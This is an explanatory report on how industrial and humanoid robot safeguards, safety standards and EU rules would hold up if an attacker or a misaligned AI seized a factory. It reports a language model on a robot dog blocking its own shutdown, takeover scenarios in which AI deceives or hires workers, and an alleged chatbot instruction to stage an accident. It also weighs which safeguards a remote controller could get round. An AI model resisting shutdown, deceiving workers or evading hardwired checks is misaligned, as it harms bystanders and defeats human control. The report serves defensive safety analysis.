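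Robots have had similar weaknesses. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) report in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* that, before the manufacturer fixed the problem, the safety controller of an industrial mobile robot could be altered remotely so that the robot no longer stopped for obstacles.

Zhu and colleagues trace such weaknesses to the decades when industrial robots had no connection to the outside world and their designers concentrated on making them reliable and safe. Robots typically lack the firewalls and encrypted communication that office computers have long had. In 2021, safety regulations were strict about keeping robots from hurting people but did not yet require protection against tampering with the safety functions.

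### Cybersecurity in the robot standards

By then the IEC had begun to connect security with machine safety. Its IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems, and the technical specification IEC TS 63074 (2023) explains how to apply that series to the safety controls of machines. Under the specification, a security weakness matters to machine safety if someone could use it to disable or weaken a safety function.

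The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity to the robot standard itself. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), an article by the Japanese safety-switch maker IDEC, lists the additions to the part on complete robot cells. They include a clause on cybersecurity and another on local control, remote control and a "single point of control". IDEC links the greater attention to cybersecurity to the need for robots to work with equipment from other manufacturers.

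Under local control, a person at the cell operates the robot, for example with the teaching unit. Under remote control, the commands come from elsewhere, such as a control room or the manufacturer's service centre. An old principle in robot safety, single point of control, is that only one of the two may move the robot at any time. While a technician is teaching the robot from inside the cell, a start command from the control room must have no effect.

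The principle guards against a colleague who doesn't know that someone is in the cell. It also stops an attacker from starting the robot remotely if the technician selects local control with a key that acts on the safety system. But if the robot controller's ordinary software keeps track of who is in charge, an attacker who has taken over that software can ignore the technician's selection.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

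A standard is voluntary unless a law, a customer or an insurer requires it. In the European Union, a 2006 directive still governs the safety of new machines. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace it from 20 January 2027, with stricter requirements in areas including cybersecurity, according to *Webinar*, an announcement by the Swedish research institute RISE.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a safety component as "a physical or digital component, including software", so a manufacturer who sells safety software separately has duties similar to those of a light curtain manufacturer.

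Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's third annex is titled "Protection against corruption", meaning interference with software or data. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains that connecting another device to a machine, directly or over the internet, must not lead to a dangerous situation. The machine also has to collect evidence of any interference with its software or configuration, whether lawful or not. A company that buys a robot in 2027 should therefore be able to find out if someone changed a speed limit, and when.

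The regulation leaves the technical details to a standard, EN 50742. According to IBF Solutions, the draft has three steps for manufacturers. The manufacturer first lists what an attacker could use to weaken a safety function, such as the safety program, the signals between sensors and motors, and every port and remote connection. It then estimates how likely an attack is from the machine's exposure, the attacker's probable skills and the time available. Finally, it combines that estimate with the harm that could follow to set a safety-related security level (SRSL), from SRSL 0 for machines on completely isolated networks to SRSL 3 where an attack is highly probable. Manufacturers who already follow the IEC 62443 series can use it instead.

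Unlike SIL and PL, the new levels grade protection against deliberate interference, so a gate interlock could have PL e and a low SRSL, or a low PL and a high SRSL.

The draft's protective measures resemble those for the welding cell and include strong authentication for safety settings, signed software and checks on the data that components exchange. If the machine detects that someone may have tampered with its safety control system, it must go to a safe state. This hinders an intruder who wants production to continue, because a clumsy change stops the robots, as one stopped the Saudi plant. Outsiders must be able to read the log, and where digital records are not practical, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace them. A log does not prevent tampering, and it helps against an attacker only if the owner reads it and the attacker cannot erase it.

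The standard is late. The draft minutes in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), from April, give a publication target of October 2026. According to IBF Solutions, national standards bodies were still voting on the final draft on 5 October.

In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies. CECIMO, the association of European machine tool makers, and its co-signatories argued that the requirements were unclear, that standards would arrive too late, and that manufacturers would have to go through two rounds of compliance. The call came from the industry that would bear the costs, but its worry about timing was justified. In April, the Commission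 told the expert group that it did not foresee a delay. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B", and the Commission took note of the suggestion.

For most machines, a manufacturer can declare compliance without outside approval. For some of the higher-risk types listed in the regulation, the manufacturer needs an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, unless harmonised standards cover all the requirements and the manufacturer follows them fully. Without a harmonised standard for cybersecurity, more manufacturers will need a notified body. Older certificates remain valid until they expire, but manufacturers may need a supplementary certificate for the new requirements.

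The regulation also covers changes to machines already in use. It defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make it necessary to add guards that require changes to the safety control system, or to take extra measures for the machine's stability or strength. Retasking a welding robot to cut sheet metal may meet this definition, in which case the factory owner would take on the manufacturer's duties. Someone who has seized the factory will ignore these duties, but the definition gives owners a reason to document what each robot is supposed to do, which makes unauthorised work easier to recognise.

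Every machine must have a way to isolate it from all its energy sources, a requirement that does not depend on software. If reconnecting the power could endanger someone, people must be able to lock the isolator, like the padlocked disconnect of a hardwired cell. Some circuits may stay live, for example to hold parts or protect information.

EN 50742 will not apply to machines installed before its publication, and IBF Solutions notes that machines often last 20 years or more. A robot delivered in the summer of 2026 could therefore still be working in the late 2040s with whatever protection its maker chose to include.

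### Attackers with AI

The security level in EN 50742 depends partly on an estimate of an attacker's likely skill. That estimate is becoming harder to make because AI models, which attackers can use as well as defenders, can now find serious flaws in widely used software. The software in safety controllers is mostly secret, which makes it harder to examine but also means that fewer people have checked it.

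Dragos called Triton hard to repeat because of the skilled work it required, such as learning how a particular plant operates and developing software for it. AI makes much of this work easier, so that 2017 assessment may be too optimistic in 2027. The draft standard accounts for this by requiring manufacturers to reconsider threats throughout a machine's life. Better AI still doesn't let a remote attacker turn a physical key, which strengthens the case for key switches that interrupt the write circuit over switches that a program reads.

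Manufacturers can use AI to search their own controllers and find the flaws first, but getting the fixes into factories takes longer. A website owner can often install an update within hours, while the owner of a robot cell may have to stop production, load the new software, and retest every safety function that the update could affect. Zhu and colleagues observe that industrial robots do not usually get regular updates, because their owners want them to run without interruption. In a cell that works around the clock, a known flaw may remain unfixed until the next planned shutdown.

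## Humanoid robots, which fall when the power is cut, 2023 to 2026

A welding arm's brakes can hold it still for years without motor power. A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its joints, so it falls over if someone cuts the power while it is walking.

A robot that leans slightly forward behaves like a broom balanced on a fingertip. Suppose its centre of mass is a small distance x₀ ahead of the point where the foot carries the weight. If nothing corrects the lean, the distance after a time t is

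x = x₀ × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(h / g).

The robot's lean grows in proportion to cosh(t/τ), which soon becomes exponential growth. Here t is time, τ = √(h/g), h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, τ is 0.3 seconds, and a lean of 2 centimetres grows to 27 centimetres within a second. By then the robot's weight is well beyond its toes. Brakes in the legs would keep the robot standing if both feet were flat on the floor, but a robot locked in mid-step tips over.

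The fall can hurt someone. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 470 joules. In the cobot example, the chest absorbed 0.4 joules at the highest permitted speed. A person in the way would absorb only part of the 470 joules, but a small fraction is enough to injure.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the fail-passive gap. Machine safety standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power and stays safe without energy or computation. A humanoid's safe state is standing still under active control, which requires a working battery, sensors and balancing software.

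### A humanoid behind a light curtain

Ding and three colleagues at Siemens in Princeton built a small cell to test how well the usual safety methods would work with a humanoid robot. They used a Unitree G1, a Chinese model found in many laboratories. It walked between two stations along a conveyor, picking up a one-inch cube at one and dropping it at the other, in a space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

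The light curtain and emergency stop button are connected to a safety controller, which sends the robot a stop message over a PROFIsafe radio link when someone breaks the beams or presses the button. A program on the robot's own computer receives the message and commands the walking software to halt. The cell has no safety relays or contactors, because cutting the power would make the robot fall. If the radio link fails, the robot has to detect the loss and stand still on its own.

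After any stop, an operator has to clear the light curtain or release the button, then acknowledge the stop on a screen. Ding and colleagues regard this as satisfying the rule against automatic restart. In a seized factory, the attacker may control that screen, and could then acknowledge a light curtain stop as soon as the person had left. The attacker could not acknowledge an emergency stop until somebody had released the button.

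### What Siemens could rate

Ding and colleagues compared their humanoid cell with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop, in which a safety controller opens two contactors. The table lists the reference design's dangerous failures per hour under the two machine safety standards, next to the parts that do the same job in their cell.

| Part of the safety function | Reference, ISO 13849-1 | Reference, IEC 62061 | Humanoid cell |
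|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain, button and input module; can be rated |
| Decision | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller; can be rated |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | Robot's computer and balancing software; no known rate |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | Unknown |

The totals amount to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 or 9,200 years of continuous operation, and both reach PL e or SIL 3. They apply only to the parts in the reference design. An engineer would have to recalculate the first two rows for the humanoid cell, but a method exists.

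Everything up to the stop command could be rated, but no such method exists for the robot's reaction to it. Nobody outside Unitree knows how often the robot's balancing software fails or which of its own faults it detects. The failure rates of the parts add up, so one unknown rate leaves the whole safety function without a grade. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim PL e or SIL 3 for the complete cell. Their restraint is to their credit, because Siemens makes the safety controller, the button and the radio equipment.

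Placing the receiving program on the robot did not solve the problem. The program follows an industrial standard for control software, but it runs on an ordinary Linux computer without the duplicated circuits of a safety controller. The rated part of the system ends where this program passes the stop command to the balancing software.

An attacker has the most to gain where stopping the robot depends on its own computer. The red button has real contacts, and the safety controller may be well protected, but an attacker who controls the robot's computer could make the robot ignore the stop command, and the cell has no contactor to cut the power. The robot's own software could also block a stop. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) reports that a language model steering a robot dog sometimes prevented its own shutdown when the button worked only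 through software, in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

### Up to a second to stand still

Ding and colleagues also broke the stopping time into steps.

| Step | Time | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects an interruption | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 ms | Setting |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 ms | Measured |
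| Radio message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 ms, limit 192 ms | Measured; limit is a setting |
| Robot's computer receives the message | 5 to 20 ms | Measured |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 0.3 to 1.0 s | Measured on video |

Their worst case is about 1.1 seconds, the sum of the longest times if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. Around nine-tenths of that falls in the last two steps, which nobody can rate. The receiver's timer allows a message up to 192 milliseconds, though, which raises the sum to 1.27 seconds. A designer placing a light curtain should use the longer time.

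At the usual walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a person covers 2 metres in 1.27 seconds, more than the length of the cell's shorter side. A robot walking towards the person at half a metre a second could add up to 0.6 metres, and the designer also has to add the allowance for an outstretched arm. Ding and colleagues deal with this by restricting where and how fast the robot may walk. They leave measurements of stopping distances and the rate of false alarms to a follow-up study.

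They did test what happens when the connection breaks, by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its cable and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few to rule out rare failures. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would still get through twelve in a row about 7% of the time.

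The range in the last step of the table is wide because a walking robot may have one foot in the air when it needs to stop. A robot with both feet on the ground can slow down quickly, but one in mid-step must first put its foot down far enough ahead to catch the moving body. In the broom model that distance is v × τ, where v is the robot's speed. At 1 metre a second the foot must land 0.3 metres ahead of the centre of mass, and at 2 metres a second 0.6 metres, which may be farther than the robot can reach in one step.

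Stopping a humanoid robot more abruptly is not always safer, because the robot may lose its balance and fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

### Deciding whether to stop or fall

According to *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026), most humanoids respond to an emergency stop by setting the commanded speed to zero and relying on the walking software to bring the robot to a halt. That works at low speed, but in a fast run or a sharp turn, forcing the robot to stay upright can end worse than a controlled fall.

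Long and colleagues trained separate stopping software for the same robot model, the G1, together with two neural networks that predict whether a stop will succeed. One network was trained on the outcomes of simulated stops. The other uses physical danger signs, such as a low body, a strong tilt or remaining speed. The robot tries to stand only if both networks have predicted success over the last several readings. Otherwise it switches to a mode in which the joints only resist movement, so it sinks to the ground instead of crashing.

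In simulation, the stopping software kept the robot upright in 173,259 of 179,650 attempts, or 96.4%. Each attempt started from a posture and speed taken from recordings of human movement that were not used in the software's training. Stops became unreliable at around 2 to 3 metres a second, roughly as the broom model would suggest. Stops that the two networks approved were more reliable, succeeding 99.78% of the time.

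These results are good for robotics research but poor by machine safety standards. If a light curtain stops the robot once a day and 3.6% of stops end in a fall, the robot falls about 1.5 × 10⁻³ times per hour, some 15 times the upper limit for PL a, the lowest grade. Not every fall would hit someone, and a robot carrying parts might fall less often than one imitating recorded movements. Even so, some additional training will not be enough to close a gap that large.

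Sun, Pan and colleagues, a group that includes three of the Siemens researchers, train a similar monitor in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), which is meant to intervene before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely. Ding and colleagues point out that such a monitor gives a probability learned from data, and that this does not by itself satisfy existing certification methods.

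### Wheels

A mobile robot with a broad wheeled base can lose power and stay where it is, provided it has brakes for slopes. Ding and colleagues group driverless transport vehicles with fixed arms and cobots, as machines with stops that engineers can already certify up to PL e or SIL 3. These vehicles also have their own safety standards, including a three-part US standard for industrial mobile robots. Its third part, on the duties of the companies that use the robots, dates from 2026 (ANSI).

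A robot that needs power to balance falls when the power is cut, whether it stands on two legs or two wheels. A humanoid upper body on a heavy four-wheeled platform stays upright. In a factory with flat floors, this design would do much of the same work as a walking humanoid, and a contactor in the battery circuit can still stop it whatever its software does. It cannot climb stairs or step over a cable duct, and it needs wider aisles.

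### A standard still in draft

Existing rules leave balancing robots out. According to the proposal for a new ISO standard, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. Factories and other facilities already use balancing robots, according to the proposal.

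The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and that "could become unstable in the absence of power", including robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *ISO/WD 25785-1*. In March 2026 the German institute DIN opened a project to adopt it as a European and German standard. By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting committee members on a committee draft. The wider national ballot and final approval are still to come, so publication is unlikely before 2027.

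Even then, it will cover only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on installing balancing robots in a particular workplace, which would have to specify, for instance, how far a light curtain must be from a machine that may need a second to stop. The first part also excludes robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control, a common way of running humanoids in demonstrations.

Other bodies have got no further. The engineers' association IEEE set up a study group on humanoids, which published its final report in September 2025 (Oitzman, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, 2025). According to Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group worked for 18 months and called for new tests of stability and of how robots fall. It produced a roadmap for standards but did not write one.

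China plans to move fastest on standards for humanoids. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028 (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). On 2 December it asked for comments on plans for nine mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids and one on their electrical safety (Zhou and Zhang, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* ["China plans a standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots"], 2026). These are proposals to start writing the standards, and Zhou and Zhang's report does not mention how a humanoid should stop.

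### Humanoids on the factory floor

Companies began trying humanoids in warehouses and car plants in 2023 and 2024, and most of this work is still in trials. China has gone furthest. Several of its household appliance makers already use humanoids in their factories, according to Zhou (2026) in *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* ("China plans standards to bring humanoid robots into more settings"). A government programme aims to be able to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, according to Xinhua. Ten thousand would equal 0.2% of the 5 million industrial robots now in use.

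In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model of this kind. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) ("DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2.5"), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while the new one moved the arms and hands.

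The robot succeeded 96% of the time. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept pace with the line. If the figure refers to single brackets, one in 25 went wrong, and somebody had to notice and correct it. An attacker without helpers would also need a way to catch and correct such errors, although the error rate is likely to fall.

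An attacker could retask a humanoid robot that follows plain-language instructions by changing a sentence, which takes much less effort than teaching a welding arm new positions. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) showed an earlier version of its model controlling all of the humanoid Apollo 2, including its legs. When asked to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walked to the table and picked up the can.

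A robot's AI model may refuse harmful requests. DeepMind has published a test with hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones, and ifeng reports that DeepMind's general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for an earlier robot model. Refusals help against an outsider who can only talk to the robot, but not against someone who controls the robot's computer and can replace the model, or when the model itself is the misaligned AI.

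### Cutting the power anyway

Ding and colleagues are concerned with everyday stops when people are close by. For an owner who has lost control of the factory, however, a fall may be acceptable, because a humanoid without power cannot work or get up until somebody restores the power. If the cell is empty, the fall damages only the robot and whatever it was carrying. Long and colleagues also accept a fall when the robot can no longer stay standing.

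A designer could also combine a controlled stop with a power cut. A hardwired category 1 stop, in which a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay whatever the software does, would suit a humanoid because the robot would have a few seconds to kneel or sit down before a contactor disconnected the battery. If the software failed to lower the robot in that time, it would fall when the power was cut, and the designer would have to keep people far enough away throughout the delay. The Siemens cell has no such timer.

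Locking off the main switch, an old safeguard, stops a welding arm at once, but a humanoid keeps walking on its battery, typically for a few hours. To stop it sooner, someone has to reach a switch on its body, which is dangerous if the robot is moving under someone else's control, or use a radio switch that opens the battery circuit without going through the robot's computer.

The charger runs on mains power, so an owner who padlocks its supply off can stop every humanoid in the building within a few hours, unless the robots can get to charged spare batteries.

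## Which safeguards would hold in a seized factory

RAND's paper on hijacked robots, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about machines that move around by themselves, such as self-driving cars, drones and household robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues warn that the most capable robots could be "one software update or hack away" from obeying a hostile state or a misaligned AI. The harms they describe are attacks, such as drones carrying explosives to fuel tanks while driverless cars block the roads. They mention production only briefly, when they suggest that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials.

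Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think that existing security practice could reduce the risks "if properly applied". Factories often don't meet that condition. Respondents to the latest German survey estimated that 27% of machines had a defeated safeguard, and the key that would probably have stopped the Triton malware was in the wrong position.

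### Who has described a seized industry

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies how advanced AI could transform the economy, described the industrial version of the scenario in a two-part 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked in the first part whether existing robots are dexterous enough for the physical work an AI might want done, Shulman replies that a very capable AI could control them well, but that there are not many of them and hands are the scarcest part. The car industry is a much larger resource, making over 60 million vehicles a year. Shulman estimates that the same mass of machines would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. The estimate is reasonable, because 60 million cars weighing a tonne and a half each would total 90 million tonnes, or 90 kilograms per robot.

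Until those robots exist, Shulman expects people to do the manual work. An AI could watch through a worker's phone and give instructions through a headset, so the worker would need little training. Shulman says that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do.

In the second part, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman puts the decisive moment of a takeover early, when AIs gain control of the computers that people use to train and supervise them. Everything may then seem to go well as people build more robots and factories, until the machines stop following orders. Patel objects that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI full access to every robot. Shulman answers that AIs would have designed the robots' software and left weaknesses in it. If so, any safety software they designed could have the same weaknesses, and only the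 parts of a safeguard that contain no program would be beyond their reach.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, similarly expects superintelligent AI to turn car factories into robot factories, as governments converted civilian industry in wartime, and to create a robot economy within months. He made the prediction in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A comment on the forum post *How quickly could robots scale up* gives a rough guess that output of combat aircraft in the Second World War grew tenfold in one or two years and then doubled annually. Those factories had workers who wanted the conversion to succeed, or at least accepted it, and an intruder would have to find such workers.

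Estimates differ on how many people an AI would need. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, wrote in January 2026 that AIs might take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, she suggests that a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks the number is more like tens of millions, because even if a robot does 99% of a job in a mine or a crawl space, somebody still has to be there for the last 1%. Cotra accepts that today's nearly automated factories still need someone to pick things up and put them down.

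### Nine safeguards and three questions

In the table below, a command is anything an attacker can send over the plant network. The answers assume that the safeguard is intact and nobody on the floor is helping the attacker.

| Safeguard | Can a command undo it? | Does it limit what the robots make? | Does the attacker need someone on the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked power disconnect | No | It stops all work | Yes, to remove the lock |
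| Fence and mechanical end stops | No | End stops do, by confining the arm | Only to move the end stops |
| Hardwired emergency stop | Not while the button is down | No | Yes, to release the button |
| Light curtain | Not if the whole circuit is hardwired | No | Yes, if a person must reset the cell after an interruption |
| Safety controller | Only by changing its program, which a key switch may prevent | No | Depends on how its reset works |
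| Zones and speed limits in the robot | Only by changing the settings | Somewhat, by confining and slowing the arm | Often, after the arm has crossed a limit |
| Force limits | Only by changing the settings, or not at all if the motors are weak | Yes, they rule out heavy work | Sometimes, after a hard contact |
| Manual reset | Not if the button connects directly to the safety relay | No | Yes, after each stop that requires it |
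| Enabling switch | Not if the mode selector acts on the safety system | No | Yes, for every movement in manual mode |

No command can move the fence, but a robot might still break through it. Axelent's *“Robot-safe” fences*, a chapter from a fence maker's handbook, calls it a misconception that a fence should withstand an impact from the robot. The safety standards require other means of limiting the robot's motion, and the fence only has to keep people out. If an attacker removed the zones in the robot's settings, an arm with no end stops might hit the fence, and people standing outside could not rely on the mesh to stop it.

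The locked disconnect gives the clearest protection because it stops the motors and also keeps anyone from programming the robot. An engineer quoted in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* points out that programming requires power. The lock is therefore off whenever technicians are programming, setting up or troubleshooting the robot.

The safeguards that are hardest to override with commands do little to limit what a factory can make. Mechanical end stops are the exception, but many robot cells now rely on settings in the robot instead.

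### A seat-frame line told to weld robot frames

Suppose a car-parts supplier welds seat frames on a line of 20 cells, and every frame passes through all of them. Someone has taken over the control software and wants the line to weld steel frames for robots instead. This is one of the easier conversions because the two products use similar tubes and welds.

A capable AI could do much of the preparation without anyone touching the line. It could design the new frame, calculate the robots' movements in a simulation, change the production schedule and order steel.

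People then have to unload tubes of the new lengths from a lorry and put them in the racks. The clamps on each turntable fit only the seat frame, so fitters have to open the gates and bolt in new fixtures. These will sit a few millimetres from their simulated positions. Cameras can correct for some of this error, but in many cells a technician will have to steer the arm to the weld points in manual mode, holding the enabling switch. The first frames will probably jam or come out crooked, and somebody has to remove them and reset the cell. In regular production the line still needs welding wire, torch tips and people to check the frames and take them away.

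*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory trial of a robot that solders motor cables, a job that used to keep an operator busy throughout. The operator is now needed only to load and unload parts, restart the machine after a fault and inspect the motors. During the trial, an inspection found two badly inserted cables, which the operator corrected by hand. The time for that stage should fall from about 319 seconds to between 160 and 176, but the whole motor takes 3,197 seconds to make, so total output should rise by only about 5%. An attacker who seized that robot would control one stage of a process that takes nearly an hour.

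If the employees of the seat-frame supplier object, they can prevent the conversion by refusing to install the fixtures. They may also want to stop the robots at once, because the attacker can still ruin frames or crash the arms. The cells are arranged in series, so locking off the power to any one cell halts the whole line's output, as the cells before it fill up with frames and the cells after it run out. A cell's disconnect should be locked off before anyone enters, because a colleague may have bypassed the gate switch years ago.

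Employees can object only if they notice something. Sammarco estimated a 0.15 probability that a person fails to press the button in an emergency. If three employees watched the line and failed independently, the probability that all three failed would be 0.15³, or about 1 in 300. But their failures wouldn't be independent if all three were looking at the same false production order.

Deceived employees are more useful to the attacker. Car suppliers change products every few years, so a new drawing with new fixtures would look like any other changeover. The employees would open the gates, bolt in the fixtures, hold the enabling switch, turn the key on the safety controller if the job required it, and press reset after every jam. Each safeguard would work as designed, and none would interrupt the conversion. Employees paid by the attacker would do the same and might also keep quiet. Shulman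 mentions that an AI with stolen money could hire people to do things "under false appearances".

A lawsuit described in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* suggests what deception by an AI might look like. It alleges that Google's Gemini told someone to go to a storage unit at Miami airport and stage an accident that would destroy a truck and eliminate the witnesses. The person waited and went home when no truck came. An allegation about one person is poor evidence that an AI could direct a workforce, but instructions to weld a frame are ordinary, and far fewer people would question them than instructions to destroy a truck.

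In this condition, the best chance of detection is outside the production line. The steel supplier sends an invoice, a haulier needs a delivery address, and a quality inspector may telephone the customer about a tolerance. Such checks help if they do not run through the seized computers. Vermeer and colleagues similarly recommend that people monitor the crucial points of each hazardous operation.

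With no staff, the attacker cannot change the fixtures or bring in new tubes. The line can weld what is already in its racks, correctly or incorrectly, until it runs out of parts or something stops it. At one frame a minute, it would use 1,440 sets of tubes a day, and few suppliers keep that many at the line. Even with an unlimited supply, the line would halt at the first stop that needs a manual reset.

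### How long the line could run without a reset

Assume that each of the 20 cells needs a manual reset once a week on average, at unpredictable moments and independently of the others. The line then needs 20/7, or about 2.9, resets a day. In any short interval each cell has the same small chance of needing one, however long it has been running, so the probability that nothing has happened yet shrinks exponentially:

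P = exp(−N × r × t),

where N is the number of cells, r the number of resets per cell per day and t the time in days. For 24 hours this gives exp(−20/7) = 0.057, or about 6%. Half of such lines would need their first reset within 5.8 hours.

The once-a-week rate is an assumption, so the next table varies it. Its last two rows use failure rates from published sources.

| Time between resets for one cell | Average wait for the line's first reset | Chance of 8 hours without one | Chance of 24 hours | Chance of a week |
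|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (assumed) | 18 days | 98% | 95% | 68% |
| 30 days (assumed) | 36 hours | 80% | 51% | 1% |
| 7 days (assumed) | 8.4 hours | 39% | 6% | 2 in a billion |
| 75 hours (one company's machines) | 3.75 hours | 12% | 0.2% | practically none |
| 87 minutes (survey of robot cells) | 4 minutes | practically none | practically none | practically none |

The 75-hour figure comes from *A method to identify Resources of opportunity* (2011), a study of one manufacturer that worked 45 weeks a year. Its machines failed at most about 45 times a year, or once per 75 hours of operation. That is once a working week, but a line running around the clock reaches 75 hours in just over three days. The study deliberately used the maximum number of failures, so a typical machine there failed less often.

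*The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) cites journal research on more than 400 factories, in which a robot cell ran for 87 minutes on average before something failed. The cells were working 88% of the time, which implies that an average repair took 12 minutes. Four-fifths of the failures came from equipment other than the robot, such as conveyors, sensors and paint guns. Sickler ran a company that sold software for monitoring robot cells, so a high failure rate suited its business.

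The survey average probably does not apply to a car-parts line. If 20 such cells ran in series with no stock of parts between them, and each stopped for 12 minutes after every 87 minutes of running, the line would work only about 27% of the time. No car supplier could accept that, so the cells in such lines must fail less often, or the conveyors between them must hold enough frames to keep the line running through short stops.

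Both sources count failures, which don't always require a reset. A jam usually means opening the gate and then resetting the cell. A sensor fault still takes an operator, who may clear it from outside without a reset. In some stops, the robot keeps its motor power and resumes without an operator. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* found that the stops available on three robots did not exactly match the standard's definitions. On one of the cobots, only a violated limit or an internal fault could trigger the stop that cuts the power at once. An external device such as a pressure-sensitive cover could not.

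*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 fault incidents in 9,834 attempts at a task by 96 robots that learn from experience, or one per 328 attempts. At that rate, a welding cell that makes one frame a minute would have a fault about every five and a half hours, though experimental robots probably fail more often than a mature production cell. The traces also contain gaps for operator breaks and for resetting the workspace between attempts. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any one time.

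Resets may also come in groups, which would help the attacker. A batch of bent tubes could jam four cells within minutes. If resets always came in fours and each cell still averaged one a week, the line would average only 0.7 groups a day, and the chance of a day without any resets would rise from 6% to 49%.

The effect of a stop also depends on the layout. If the 20 cells worked independently, each with its own supply of parts, a stop in one would not affect the rest. If each cell needed one reset a week on average, about seven would still be running after a week and three after two weeks. After 30 days, there would be a one-in-four chance that at least one was still running. Independent cells would therefore stop gradually, but they would also get less done together, because a robot frame needs more welding than one cell can do.

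### Objections

Each emergency stop covers only part of a plant. On a line where each cell feeds the next, locking one cell is still enough to stop the line. Where cells run independently, employees should know in advance where the upstream power switch is, because a map on the screens of a seized plant may be wrong.

A more serious objection is that many modern cells let an operator acknowledge a stop on a screen. Ding and colleagues do this in the Siemens humanoid cell, and plan to test it with repeated resets and false alarms. If an attacker could remotely acknowledge four-fifths of the stops on the seat-frame line, each cell would need a visit only once in five weeks, and the line's chance of running for 24 hours without a visit would rise from 6% to 56%. So a reset button wired straight to the safety relay makes a large difference to an unstaffed line, although a well-designed screen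 may do just as well for ordinary safety. Jams would remain a problem with either kind of reset, because a bent tube has to be physically removed.

Safeguards protect bystanders but do not check what is being made, so the seat-frame line is hard to convert because of its fixtures, not its gates and light curtains. Many factories want cells with a camera and a general-purpose gripper because they can handle changing products without new tooling, but these cells lack the fixtures that happen to make the seat-frame line hard to convert.

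An attacker can also trigger stops. A single false signal can halt a cell, and safety systems are not designed to prevent this, because a safeguard that ignored doubtful signals would be less safe. Someone who wanted to extort money from the owner or interrupt a supplier's deliveries could do a lot of damage this way. Frequent false stops may also lead to more bypassed gates, since the German surveys found that employees most often defeat the safeguards that get in their way. A run of stops with no visible cause is a reason to suspect the control system before the switch.

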